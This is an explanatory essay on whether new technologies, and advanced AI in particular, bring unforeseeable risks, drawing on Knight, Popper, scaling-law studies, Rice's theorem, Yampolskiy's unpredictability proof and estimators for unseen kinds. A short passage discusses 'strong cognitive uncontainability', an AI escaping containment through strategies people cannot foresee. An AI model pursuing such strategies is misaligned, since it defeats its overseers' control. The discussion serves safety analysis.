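# Do New Technologies Always Bring Unforeseen Risks? Qualitative Change and the Predictability of AI

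## What the argument claims

People who introduce a new technology rarely know everything it will do. Economists and historians of technology have long asked how much these people could know if they tried harder. The question now has practical importance for artificial intelligence (AI), because governments and companies are deciding how fast to build it and under what rules. One common argument for caution is that new technologies have always produced qualitative changes that nobody foresaw, that AI is such a technology, and that advanced AI therefore carries risks nobody can predict.

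A mild form of this idea has official backing in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), where over 100 independent experts listed among the technical obstacles to managing AI that "new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably". The general form is older than today's AI. In *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change*, the media critic Neil Postman (1998) compared a new technology to a drop of red dye that colours a whole beaker of clear water. In the same way, the printing press produced a different Europe. He urged caution because the consequences of technological change are "always vast, often unpredictable and largely irreversible", but he did not claim that they are always unpredictable.

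Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Past technologies brought qualitative changes (new kinds of effect, as opposed to more or less of an old one) that the people responsible did not foresee.
2. Some of those changes did serious harm.
3. Advanced AI is a technology of the same kind.
4. Therefore advanced AI carries risks that nobody can predict.

Few people would dispute premise 2. The problems are in premises 1 and 3, and in the step to the conclusion, where "did not foresee" changes to "nobody can predict" without comment.

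### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

An effect is unforeseen if the people responsible did not predict it, and unforeseeable if nobody with the knowledge and methods of the time could have predicted it. In his talk, Postman describes a blacksmith around 1900 who praises the automobile because he expects it to help his trade. The automobile destroyed his trade, "as perhaps an intelligent blacksmith would have known", so the effect was unforeseen but foreseeable. Liability law makes a similar distinction. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), liability for damage done by an AI system depends on whether any available and diligent method could have anticipated the harm, and the designers' own failure to anticipate it is not enough to decide the question.

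With that distinction in hand, premise 1 turns out to have at least three readings, and they support very different conclusions about AI.

On the weakest reading, the argument claims that every new technology has some effect that nobody foresaw. This is nearly trivial, because a widely used technology has too many effects for anyone to list beforehand. It implies that AI will surprise people somehow, but the surprise might be pleasant or too small to matter, so this reading gives developers and governments no reason to change their plans.

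A more substantial reading is that every new technology brings some serious harm that the people responsible did not foresee. A single technology whose serious harms were all foreseen would refute this claim. A defender could weaken "every" to "most" or "many", and the claim would still matter, since even a fair chance of a serious unforeseen harm is worth worrying about. Applied to AI, this reading means that current lists of dangers probably omit something important. But if the missing harm can be discovered in advance, ordinary diligence, such as more testing and questions from a wider range of people, might find it.

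The strongest reading is that every new technology brings some serious harm that nobody *could* have foreseen. If that holds for AI, study before release will always miss some serious harm, and the useful precautions are those that work even when nobody knows what the harm will be. Only this reading supports the conclusion as stated in step 4, but it is also by far the hardest to defend. Historians can look up what people predicted, but a long list of surprises doesn't show that people could not have predicted them with more effort. It is easy to defend the trivial reading and then draw the conclusion that needs the strongest one.

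*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* makes a related argument that avoids this problem. Its premise is that rapid and dramatic change is hard to steer, which could be true even if everyone foresaw the change.

### Knight on risk and uncertainty

Predicting that there will be unpredictable harms is odd but not contradictory. A fire insurer knows that some houses in a city will burn this year without knowing which ones. Whether AI is like that depends on a distinction between two kinds of ignorance that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where the spread of outcomes in a group of instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases where no one can form such a group because the situation is nearly unique.

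In practice, risk differs from uncertainty in that it can be removed by pooling. An insurer that covers enough houses turns unpredictable fires into a steady yearly cost. Knight's example of uncertainty is a manufacturer deciding whether to extend his factory. The manufacturer calculates an estimate and could express his confidence in it as a fraction. But no other decisions are similar enough to check that fraction against, so Knight thought it meaningless to call it an objective probability. He also briefly mentioned a further class of events so revolutionary that failing to expect them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

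Knight conceded that risk and uncertainty differ in degree. Nothing is absolutely unique, so anyone can form a class of similar cases by defining similarity loosely enough. Calling AI "a technology of the same kind", as premise 3 does, puts it in a class with the printing press and the automobile. The looser the class, the more past cases it contains and the less we can learn about AI from each one. Strictly, in Knight's vocabulary, an unpredictable risk is a contradiction, and the argument is about uncertainty. Most writers on AI use "risk" in the everyday sense of a chance of harm, whether or not anyone can measure it.

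### What a language model is

Much of the evidence about AI comes from language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing nodes arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that represent these strengths make up most of the model's parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

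An algorithm sets these numbers during training. The model is given a stretch of human-written text and assigns probabilities to the next word or part of a word. The algorithm compares this prediction with the word that actually followed and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The process repeats over an enormous quantity of text, for weeks or months. The average error is called the loss, and the total number of arithmetic operations is called the training compute. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass a check for correctness.

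Researchers test the finished model's abilities on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Loss measures how well the model predicts text on average, but researchers cannot tell from the loss whether the model can add, translate or write a working program.

The surprises come from that gap. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, explained how models acquire abilities that no one trained them for directly. To predict what a character in a story will say next, it helps to track what the character wants and which events the character knows about. Training therefore favours parameters that do some of this tracking, although its only target is the next word. Nolfi wrote that the range of these abilities surprised even the developers. Unlike an engineer who specifies what a bridge is for and how it will carry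 the load, the developers of a language model specify a training process and then have to find out what it produced.

### Steinhardt's version

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied the argument to AI in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022). He started from the physicist Philip Anderson's idea that an increase in quantity can produce a qualitative change. For example, a small amount of uranium does nothing special, but a large amount packed densely produces a nuclear reaction. Steinhardt used "emergence" for any qualitative change that results from an increase in scale, whether gradual or sudden, and "phase transition" for the sudden cases. He gave four examples from the history of machine learning.

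The earliest is storage. Researchers had discussed machines that learn from data since the 1950s, but learning became the dominant approach only in the 1980s and 1990s, when storing the data became affordable. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars. IBM published its first statistical translation model in 1988. IBM trained it on 2.87 million sentences of parliamentary proceedings, which would have been difficult to work with a decade earlier.

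The next change came from increased computing power. Neural networks with many layers do worse than simpler methods when data and computing power are scarce, but better when there is enough of both. Machine translation moved from systems that specialists built with hand-coded features to neural networks, and later to lightly fine-tuned general models, which made most of the earlier specialist work obsolete.

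Few-shot learning is a language model's ability to do a new task from a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. It appeared in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, though their developers had never trained them for it. GPT-3's translation score on BLEU, a standard scale, rose from 5 to 25 between the versions with 100 million and 400 million parameters. The fourth example is "grokking", in which a network that has only memorised its training examples starts to solve new ones after much longer training.

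Most researchers in Steinhardt's field predict the future by extending measured trends. But one of those trends is that qualitative changes are arriving more often. He dated his four examples to about 1995, about 2015, 2020 and 2021. Anyone who extends that trend should expect other trends to break increasingly often, so he argued that pure extrapolation is "self-defeating" as a way of predicting the future.

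The list is neat, but it is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks. Steinhardt admitted in a note that it probably suffers from selection bias and recency effects, though he expected the point to survive a more careful count and offered to bet on further abrupt changes. These biases matter because the acceleration rests on only four dates, two of them from the couple of years before he wrote. A writer who remembers recent events best would produce the same kind of list even if the field were not accelerating. The examples also differ in type. Storage and compute changed which methods researchers could use, few-shot learning changed what a finished model could do, and grokking happens within a single training run. The storage example was also partly foreseen. Warren Weaver had proposed statistical translation in 1949, but researchers lacked the machines and the text for it.

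Steinhardt did not think prediction was hopeless either. In his overview of the essay's series, *More Is Different for AI*, he warned that some important failures will not appear in any existing system and may then emerge too quickly for anyone to wait and see. He wanted researchers to use thought experiments alongside trends, although the essay gives no example of a thought experiment that predicted any of the four changes. Yet he also held that experimental findings "generalize surprisingly far". He therefore supports the claim that serious changes go unforeseen, but not the much stronger claim that nobody could foresee them.

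### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

A month later a group at the AI company Anthropic made a sharper division. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable particular abilities. The predictable part takes the form of a scaling law, a fitted formula relating loss to the resources spent. For training compute *C* it has roughly the shape

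*L*(*C*) = *a* · *C*^(−*b*),

with constants *a* and *b* that researchers estimate from smaller models. Each doubling of compute then multiplies the loss by the same factor. The fit held closely over several orders of magnitude, provided that model size and data grew along with compute, although the loss must eventually level off, since no model can predict text perfectly.

Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples of particular abilities that improved abruptly as models grew. On three-digit addition, every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters was right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion reached 8%, and the one with 175 billion reached 80%. Gopher, a model from DeepMind, stayed under 30% on a broad exam-style benchmark (guessing gives 25%) at all sizes below 6 billion parameters, and scored 60% at 280 billion. Among Google's models for writing programs,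 the share of attempts that solved a problem rose from 6% to 13% between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters, after changing very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to forecasting the weather, where the average temperature of July is easier to predict than the temperature on one afternoon. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes smoothly.

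Some of their evidence points to another type of surprise, which involves no sudden jump. They gave language models short descriptions of real defendants from Florida and asked which would reoffend, a use they considered wrong. Accuracy improved with model size, reaching 63% for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program, reached 66%. When the description included race, the largest model wrongly flagged Black defendants 2.21 times as often as white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The toxicity of generated text also rose smoothly with model size. Someone who had thought to measure these things in small models could have projected the trend. The danger was that people can give a general-purpose system any request, and nobody lists every request beforehand.

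Ganguli and colleagues made the strong claim that particular abilities "can't be predicted ahead of time". They showed only that some abilities had gone unpredicted, and they wrote that it was unclear when or why the jumps occur. Their evidence supports calling these abilities unforeseen, but leaves open whether they were unforeseeable. Their economic point stands either way. A reliable scaling law lets a company calculate how much a lower loss will cost, which makes large investments less risky, and those investments bring unpredicted abilities sooner.

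### Four things one might predict

"Is AI predictable?" is therefore too coarse a question. At least four targets need separate treatment.

One is the **overall trend**, which is how the loss, or an aggregate measure of results on many tasks, changes as developers spend more on training.

Another is a **particular ability**, such as whether the next model will be able to add three-digit numbers or find a flaw in a piece of software. Nolfi separated the question of what a model of a given size will be able to do from the question of what language models could ever do. He suspected that there is a limit to what they could ever do, because people wrote the training text and predicting it requires skills that people have. He acknowledged that this limit does not apply to systems that learn by trial and error, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero. Developers now also train language models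 this way, using a good deal of reinforcement learning, so the limit is less reassuring than it was in 2023.

A **particular action** is what a given system does in a given situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines two degrees of predictability for such actions. Suppose an observer has watched an AI system in one setting and wants to know what it will do in a changed one. Several internal models of the world may fit everything the observer saw and still lead to different choices. The system is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one choice, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety, provided the choice ruled out is the dangerous one. Guessing whether a system will get a single question right is a simpler task, but Carlini found that people did only marginally better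 than chance at it with GPT-4, a result that appears in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025).

The last target is an **effect on society**, such as a change in employment or in how well students think after years of using a chatbot. These effects depend on what users, companies and legislators do as well as on the system, so even a perfect forecast of a model's abilities would not be enough to predict them. Postman's examples and most of the history behind premise 1 are about effects on society, while the evidence from Steinhardt and Ganguli and colleagues is mainly about abilities. Someone who cites both the printing press and three-digit addition for the same conclusion is therefore relying on two different claims, either of which could be true without the other.

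## Proofs that some things cannot be predicted

A proof could show that some things are impossible to foresee, which a list of past surprises cannot. If logic rules out predicting some fact about the future, no amount of diligence will help. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have offered several such arguments. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) gathered a number of them and added his own proof about systems smarter than people. Much of this work is sound, but its conclusions are narrower than they seem.

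### Popper on future knowledge

The most famous argument is by the philosopher Karl Popper. His targets were Marxism and other theories that claim to find laws of history and to derive the future of society from them. He called such theories historicism. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* copies out the argument from the 1957 preface to Popper's book *The Poverty of Historicism*. In slightly simpler words, it goes:

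1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can support historical predictions.
5. Therefore historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

The argument depends on its second step. Popper thought this step convincing in itself, because if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He accepted that this was not a proof but said he had one, which he later published in *The Open Universe* (1982). It shows that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded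 from this that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

A simple example shows why self-prediction is difficult. Suppose a computer has to announce at noon whether a lamp will be on at one o'clock, and its program then sets the lamp to the opposite of what it announced. Every announcement will be false, but an engineer outside the machine who has read the program can predict the lamp perfectly. So a system that cannot predict itself may still be predictable to someone else. Human society has no outside observer, so Popper's result bears on forecasts of what AI researchers will discover. It bears much less on a finished AI system, which people can study from outside.

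Popper wrote in the preface that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. Economists can still test a theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

These conditional predictions were central to another of Popper's arguments. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, natural scientists mostly predict that if X happens, Y will happen. To predict outright that Y will happen, they must also establish that the conditions hold. Astronomers can do this for eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, while society is neither. Popper also distinguished laws, which are universal, from trends, which may stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change.

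By that standard a scaling law is a trend, despite its name, because researchers can't learn from the fit alone what would make it fail. They can still use it to make conditional predictions of the loss for a given amount of compute. Popper granted that trends can be useful in practice, and a company planning its next model needs no more than that.

### The invention of the wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, illustrated Popper's second step in *After Virtue* (1981) with a story in which fully predicting an invention amounts to making it. Two people in the Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that someone will soon invent the wheel. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it.

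*Notes on After Virtue* (2025), a reader's summary of MacIntyre's book, lists this as one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. The others are each person's own future actions, pure chance, and the game-like character of social life, in which people play several games at once and sometimes don't know which ones. The summary also lists four sources of predictability: schedules, statistical regularities (including unexplained ones), the regularity of nature, and causal patterns such as the effect of social status on people's opportunities. MacIntyre accepted that some things can be predicted, but he attacked managers and social scientists who claimed law-like knowledge of human behaviour.

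He had made a similar case in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), arguing that social scientists cannot explain things as natural scientists do because people and societies are not predictable in the way such explanations require. The philosopher Charles Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of this but gave a different reason. Many human events are partly constituted by how the people in them interpret themselves. For example, whether a daily conversation with a chatbot amounts to friendship, therapy or a game may depend on ideas about chatbots that its users haven't formed yet. This makes effects on society hard to predict for reasons unrelated to how the software works.

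### What the second premise excludes

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it yet. This doesn't show that there will be any such knowledge, or that nobody can predict what people will later accept as true. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

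I would be unreasonable, on this view, to bet against future surprises, and the article doesn't do so.

The article criticizes Popper for claiming to have proved by logic something that people actually believe because of past experience. This criticism seems right, and it matters here because appealing to past experience again raises the question of whether someone could have predicted past discoveries.

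Even if the second step is true, it only rules out stating the content of a discovery before anyone makes it. People can still predict that someone will solve a problem, or how quickly a field will advance. Mises Wire mentions that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a television.

In London in September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. Szilard reasoned that if a neutron could split an atom of some element and release two neutrons, those could split two more atoms, and the reaction would sustain itself. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he saw that the reaction could cause explosions. Nobody had yet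 discovered nuclear fission. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for it in uranium in December 1938. By then, Szilard had almost given up after tests on other elements failed.

Szilard did not know which element would work or when someone would find it, and to that extent Popper was right. But Szilard described the mechanism and its danger five years before the crucial discovery. He used the same public knowledge as the best-informed person in the field, who had missed the danger, so the danger was foreseeable even though most physicists did not foresee it.

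The wheel is also an unusually favourable example for MacIntyre, because anyone who can describe a wheel can more or less make one. With most later technologies, someone can describe what a device will do without knowing how to build it. A forecaster can predict that the next language model will add three-digit numbers correctly without knowing any of its parameters. MacIntyre's argument therefore applies to predicting new methods of building AI, but hardly at all to predicting what AI systems will be able to do.

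### From the parts to the whole

Popper and MacIntyre were concerned with what people will discover, while other arguments deal with systems in which people already understand how at least the parts work.

In *More Is Different* (1972), Philip Anderson, whose slogan Steinhardt borrowed, accepted that everything in nature obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to reconstruct the universe from them. Large collections of particles have properties that call for new concepts and new research. For example, physicists discovered superconductivity, in which some cold metals carry a current without resistance, in 1911. They had the relevant laws of quantum mechanics by the late 1920s, but nobody explained superconductivity satisfactorily until 1957.

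In 1962 Brian Josephson used the new theory of superconductivity to predict that a current would flow between two superconductors through a thin insulating barrier, even without a voltage. Anderson helped confirm this in an experiment the following year. Physicists had failed for thirty years to derive superconductivity from the laws of particles, but once they had a theory at the right level, they predicted a new effect within five years. Anderson claimed that it is hard to derive the whole from its parts, which leaves open the possibility of predicting the whole by studying it directly. Researchers who fit scaling laws do this by measuring whole models and ignoring the individual parameters.

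Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2009), in *More Really Is Different*, gave Anderson's claim a mathematical form. They considered an idealised magnet, an infinite grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and interact with their neighbours according to a repeating pattern. They showed how to choose the interactions so that the grid's lowest-energy arrangement records the history of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change colour step by step under a fixed rule. Some cellular automata can carry out any computation that a computer can. For these, the magnet's overall magnetisation depends on what the computation does in the long run, which no general method can work out for every case. A physicist could therefore know every interaction exactly and still have no general method for calculating a large-scale property of the magnet.

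The result is rigorous, but it applies only to an infinite grid. For a finite grid, someone could in principle try every arrangement, although even 100 tiny magnets have about 10^30 arrangements. The result also rules out only a method that works for every pattern of interactions, and physicists have solved many particular magnets.

### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram (2023) also starts from cellular automata in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, which applies his idea of computational irreducibility to AI. Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without following it through every day in between. A computationally irreducible system allows no such shortcut, and the only way to find out what it will do is to go through all the steps. Wolfram found in the 1980s that even tiny programs with very simple rules seem to behave this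 way in some cases.

He explained it by his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the hypothesis that almost all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can carry out equally sophisticated computations. A person who tries to predict what such a system will do before it does it is therefore using a brain or computer that can't carry out more sophisticated computations than the system itself. Wolfram pointed out in *Can AI Solve Science?* that using an AI wouldn't help, because it would have to do the same work. Nobody has proved the principle in general.

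Wolfram argued that if an AI system or its surroundings are computationally irreducible, no set of rules can guarantee that the system will never do anything bad. But he also held that every irreducible system contains endless "pockets" of reducibility, which are features that people can predict even though they cannot predict everything. In a cellular automaton, for instance, someone might establish that the leftmost cell will always be black. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy quotes, found that some irreducible systems become predictable when described without small-scale detail. This resembles the contrast that Ganguli and colleagues drew between a model's smooth average loss and its erratic results on single tasks.

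It is also unclear how irreducible language models are. Wolfram suspected that ChatGPT mostly did "quite shallow" computation, because data passes through the network once for each piece of text it generates, with no arbitrary looping. He acknowledged that feeding the text back in might make unlimited computation possible in principle. His observation is less reassuring now that developers train models to write long stretches of intermediate reasoning before they answer, which makes much heavier use of that feedback.

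Even if a system were completely irreducible, developers could run a copy and see what it does before they release it. They would have to run the computation to learn the result, but they would still learn it before any harm occurred. However, they can test the copy only on situations they have thought of or can generate, and the system will encounter others after release.

### Rice's theorem and the choice of program

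Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever printing the word "yes". The theorem states that no method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that no method can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, running for ever if the verdict is "stops" and stopping if the verdict is "runs for ever". The verdict would be wrong either way, as with the lamp.

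Suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether programs ever print "yes". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when P stops, so checking it would reveal whether P stops. Turing showed that no method can do this for every P, so the perfect checker cannot exist. Nobody can build a perfect detector of harmful programs either, because the same reasoning works if the new program deletes the user's files instead of printing "yes".

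The theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but some programs can still be checked without running them. Anyone can see that a program which prints "no" a hundred times and then stops will never print "yes". Rahwan and Cebrian, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, therefore went too far when they took Turing and the logician Alonzo Church to have shown that nobody can ensure that an algorithm has certain properties without running it. Designers can choose a program that they are able to check. In 2009, for example, a team in Australia completed a proof that about 8,700 lines of code at the core of an operating system called seL4 do what the specification requires.

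This reply is weak because developers choose language models for their performance and find the parameters by training. The main obstacle to checking the resulting model is the number of possible inputs, not Rice's theorem. Producing one piece of text takes a fixed number of operations and always ends, so in principle someone could check a model's response to every possible input of a given length. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 pieces. Nobody can try them all, and nobody has found another way to prove much about large models.

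Designers can still put a checkable program around an uncheckable one. Suppose a company lets a language model propose payments, but ordinary code refuses any payment above $100. If the model has no other way to pay, the company knows that no single payment will exceed $100, whatever the model does. But the model could still make a thousand payments of $99, unless someone anticipated that and limited the total too. People may be able to rule out one particular surprise this way without giving up much, even if, as Wolfram believed, they can systematically avoid surprises only by giving up the full power of computation.

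### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy's own proof is about intelligence, not computation in general. It assumes that a superintelligence is a system smarter than any person, and then argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
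4. But by definition no person is, so the supposition is false.

The proof shows that a person cannot predict all of the decisions, but it does not rule out predicting nearly all of them. For example, when the best chess program in the world has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it. The proof also does not show how many decisions are unpredictable, or whether any of those are dangerous.

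The third step also assumes that the person works without help. Someone who runs a copy of the system can see what it decides without becoming any smarter. Supervising a system also doesn't require predicting it, since a supervisor might recognise a bad plan that he could never have come up with himself. People often manage experts this way, although it fails when they cannot understand the plan.

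Yampolskiy conceded part of this, writing that unpredictability does not rule out statistical prediction that is better than chance, and that people can still aim for safer AI. Yet he concluded that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", which does not follow from his proof. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if it rules out the disastrous decisions. His proof doesn't address whether anyone can achieve this for a very capable system.

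### Predicting the result without the moves

The idea behind the proof goes back to the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In a 1993 essay, he described how writers who tried to imagine the technological future in detail met "an opaque wall" once their stories included intelligence beyond the human level. Yampolskiy uses the name Vinge's Principle for the claim that a lower intelligence cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a higher one.

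Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, added in 2008 that this kind of unpredictability differs from random noise. Someone watching a more intelligent agent pursue a goal may become less sure of its actions but more sure of the outcome.

Chess makes this precise. Players have Elo ratings, numbers calculated from their past results. If player A has rating *R*_A and player B has rating *R*_B, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

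*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1, and A's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over 100 games A should score about 91 points, perhaps from 82 wins and 18 draws. The formula doesn't predict individual moves. If B could predict all of A's moves, B could play them too and would not be 400 points weaker. At a gap of 800 points, A's expected score rises to 0.99, so the result is more certain even though A's moves are harder for B to predict.

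Yampolskiy suggested that surprise grows roughly in proportion to the gap in intelligence. The chess example shows that this can be true of actions, while outcomes can become less surprising as the gap grows.

This may be less reassuring outside chess, for three reasons. The stronger player is known to be trying to win, whereas developers may not know exactly what an AI system's goals are. Elo ratings also summarise many past games, so the result of the next one is something like Knight's insurable risk, but a new kind of AI system has no such record. Finally, only the result counts in chess, while a person who asks an AI system to cure a disease also cares a great deal about how it does so. Yampolskiy pointed out that there are many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects.

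The rules of chess also fix what is possible. Contributors to Arbital, a website on AI theory, used the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for cases in which an agent knows facts that people don't and can use them in strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful. They compared this to people in the tenth century trying to contain people from the twentieth. Proofs cannot settle what probability to give to strategies that nobody has thought of, so people have to estimate it. But well-understood domains do limit what an agent can do. For example, even a very intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry.

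Others have argued for broader predictions of this type. The physicist Michael Nielsen, a co-author of the 2009 proof about magnets, thought it ridiculous to claim that people can't make any useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, since they can at least rule out what the laws of physics forbid. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that the values of the people who create a superintelligence might largely determine what the world becomes. This assumes that those people can give the system the values they intend, which is in doubt.

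### What the proofs rule out

The results look quite different once they are sorted by what someone is trying to predict.

| Target | What the arguments rule out | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trend | Treating a fitted trend as a universal law | Extending the trend, on the condition that its causes persist |
| Particular ability | Describing an undiscovered method in full; a general procedure that can determine what any program will do | Predicting that an ability will appear, or when; testing the finished system |
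| Particular action | Unaided prediction of every decision of a smarter system; shortcuts for irreducible programs | Predicting many decisions, excluding dangerous ones, running a copy, choosing a design that people can check |
| Effect on society | A complete scientific forecast of history, so far as history depends on new knowledge | Conditional forecasts, and early warnings like Szilard's |

None of these arguments contains a premise about harm. Yampolskiy's reasoning applies to any chess program that plays better than every human, and such programs have been harmless for decades. Rice's theorem applies to accounting software as much as to weapons software. The conclusion that advanced AI will bring a serious, unforeseeable harm therefore requires evidence about the technology itself, showing that the harmful behaviour is one of the things that cannot be predicted.

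## Estimating the chance of something never seen before

It may be possible to estimate how likely a surprise is, even though nobody can describe it in advance. Biologists cataloguing a forest's insects, for example, estimate the chance that the next one they catch will belong to a species they haven't recorded. If people could do the same for technologies, they could put a probability on premise 1 of the argument for caution.

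### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the classic method in the eighteenth century. If something has happened in *n* of *N* past trials, his rule of succession puts the probability that it will happen in the next trial at

(*n* + 1) / (*N* + 2).

Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, call this the oldest Bayesian account of such reasoning after Bayes's own. (Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence comes in.) The statistician Sandy Zabell (1989) set out the rule's assumptions: the trials are independent, they share one unknown probability *p* of success, and before the first trial every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The formula is the average of these values, weighted by how well each fits the record.

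Suppose a historian lists 20 technologies, and each caused a serious harm that the people responsible did not foresee. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a probability of 21/22, or about 95%, that the next technology will do the same.

That probability is high, but it doesn't support the word "always". On the same assumptions, the probability that the next *m* technologies will all bring such a harm is 21/(21 + *m*). This is 51% for the next 20 and 17% for the next 100, and it approaches zero as *m* grows. Someone who uses Laplace's rule can therefore be nearly sure about the next technology while giving zero probability to an endless run without exceptions. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a different rule that, as Wagenmakers and colleagues explain, gives such universal claims a positive probability. Someone defending "always" needs a rule like Haldane's, but Laplace's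 rule is enough for someone worried about AI, who only needs to predict the next case.

The more serious problem is how the historian chose the 20 cases. If she picked them because they had surprised people, she would find unforeseen harm in 20 out of 20 whether 99% of all technologies bring it or only 1% do. Every value of *p* then fits her record equally well, so the average stays at 1/2, as it was before she collected any cases. The list would still prove that such harms happen, but we couldn't use it to estimate how often. Whether real collections of cases have this fault depends on who compiled them and for what purpose.

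### New kinds

Laplace's rule also needs someone to define the event beforehand. "Brings an unforeseen harm" is such a definition, but a person preparing for AI may want to know the chance that the next harm will be of a kind that is on nobody's list. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, traced attempts to answer this back to the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who added one more category in 1838 for kinds not yet observed. If *t* kinds are known at the start and someone then makes *N* observations, De Morgan's rule gives a new kind the probability

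1 / (*N* + *t* + 1).

Zabell described an urn that produces these probabilities. It starts with *t* balls of different colours and one black ball. Each ball drawn goes back with an extra ball, which is the same colour if the drawn ball was coloured and an entirely new colour if it was black. There is always just one black ball, so new colours become rarer as the urn fills up.

It seems odd to assign probabilities to things that nobody has thought of. Zabell's solution was to assign them to the way observations fall into groups. An explorer who has never heard of pandas can't have an opinion about pandas. She can still have an opinion about how likely it is that the first and seventh animals she meets will belong to one species and the third to a species of its own. If she thinks that only the sizes of the groups matter, and not the order of the sightings, a theorem by the mathematician John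 Kingman describes every consistent set of beliefs she could hold. One standard choice among them leads back to De Morgan's rule, with a weight *θ* on the black ball:

*θ* / (*N* + *t* + *θ*).

The rule is coherent, but its answer depends heavily on the weight. After 200 observations with no kinds known at the start, the chance of a new kind is about 0.5% with a weight of 1 and about 6% with a weight of 13. With a fixed weight, the chance is also the same whether the 200 observations were all alike or all different, which anyone exploring a forest would find hard to accept.

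### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing found a way to let the observations decide. While breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, he realised that it is informative to count how many kinds have appeared once, how many twice, and so on. His statistical assistant, I. J. Good, published work on the method in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

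(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

Suppose a company has recorded 200 failures of its customer-service chatbot and sorted them into kinds, 12 of which occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a kind the company has never seen is 12/200, or 6%.

This works because each failure can be compared with the other 199 in the record. Of the 200 failures, 12 were the only one of their kind, so each of those would have surprised someone who knew only about the rest. A good record therefore lets the company measure how often past failures would have surprised it, which turns some of what Knight called uncertainty into risk.

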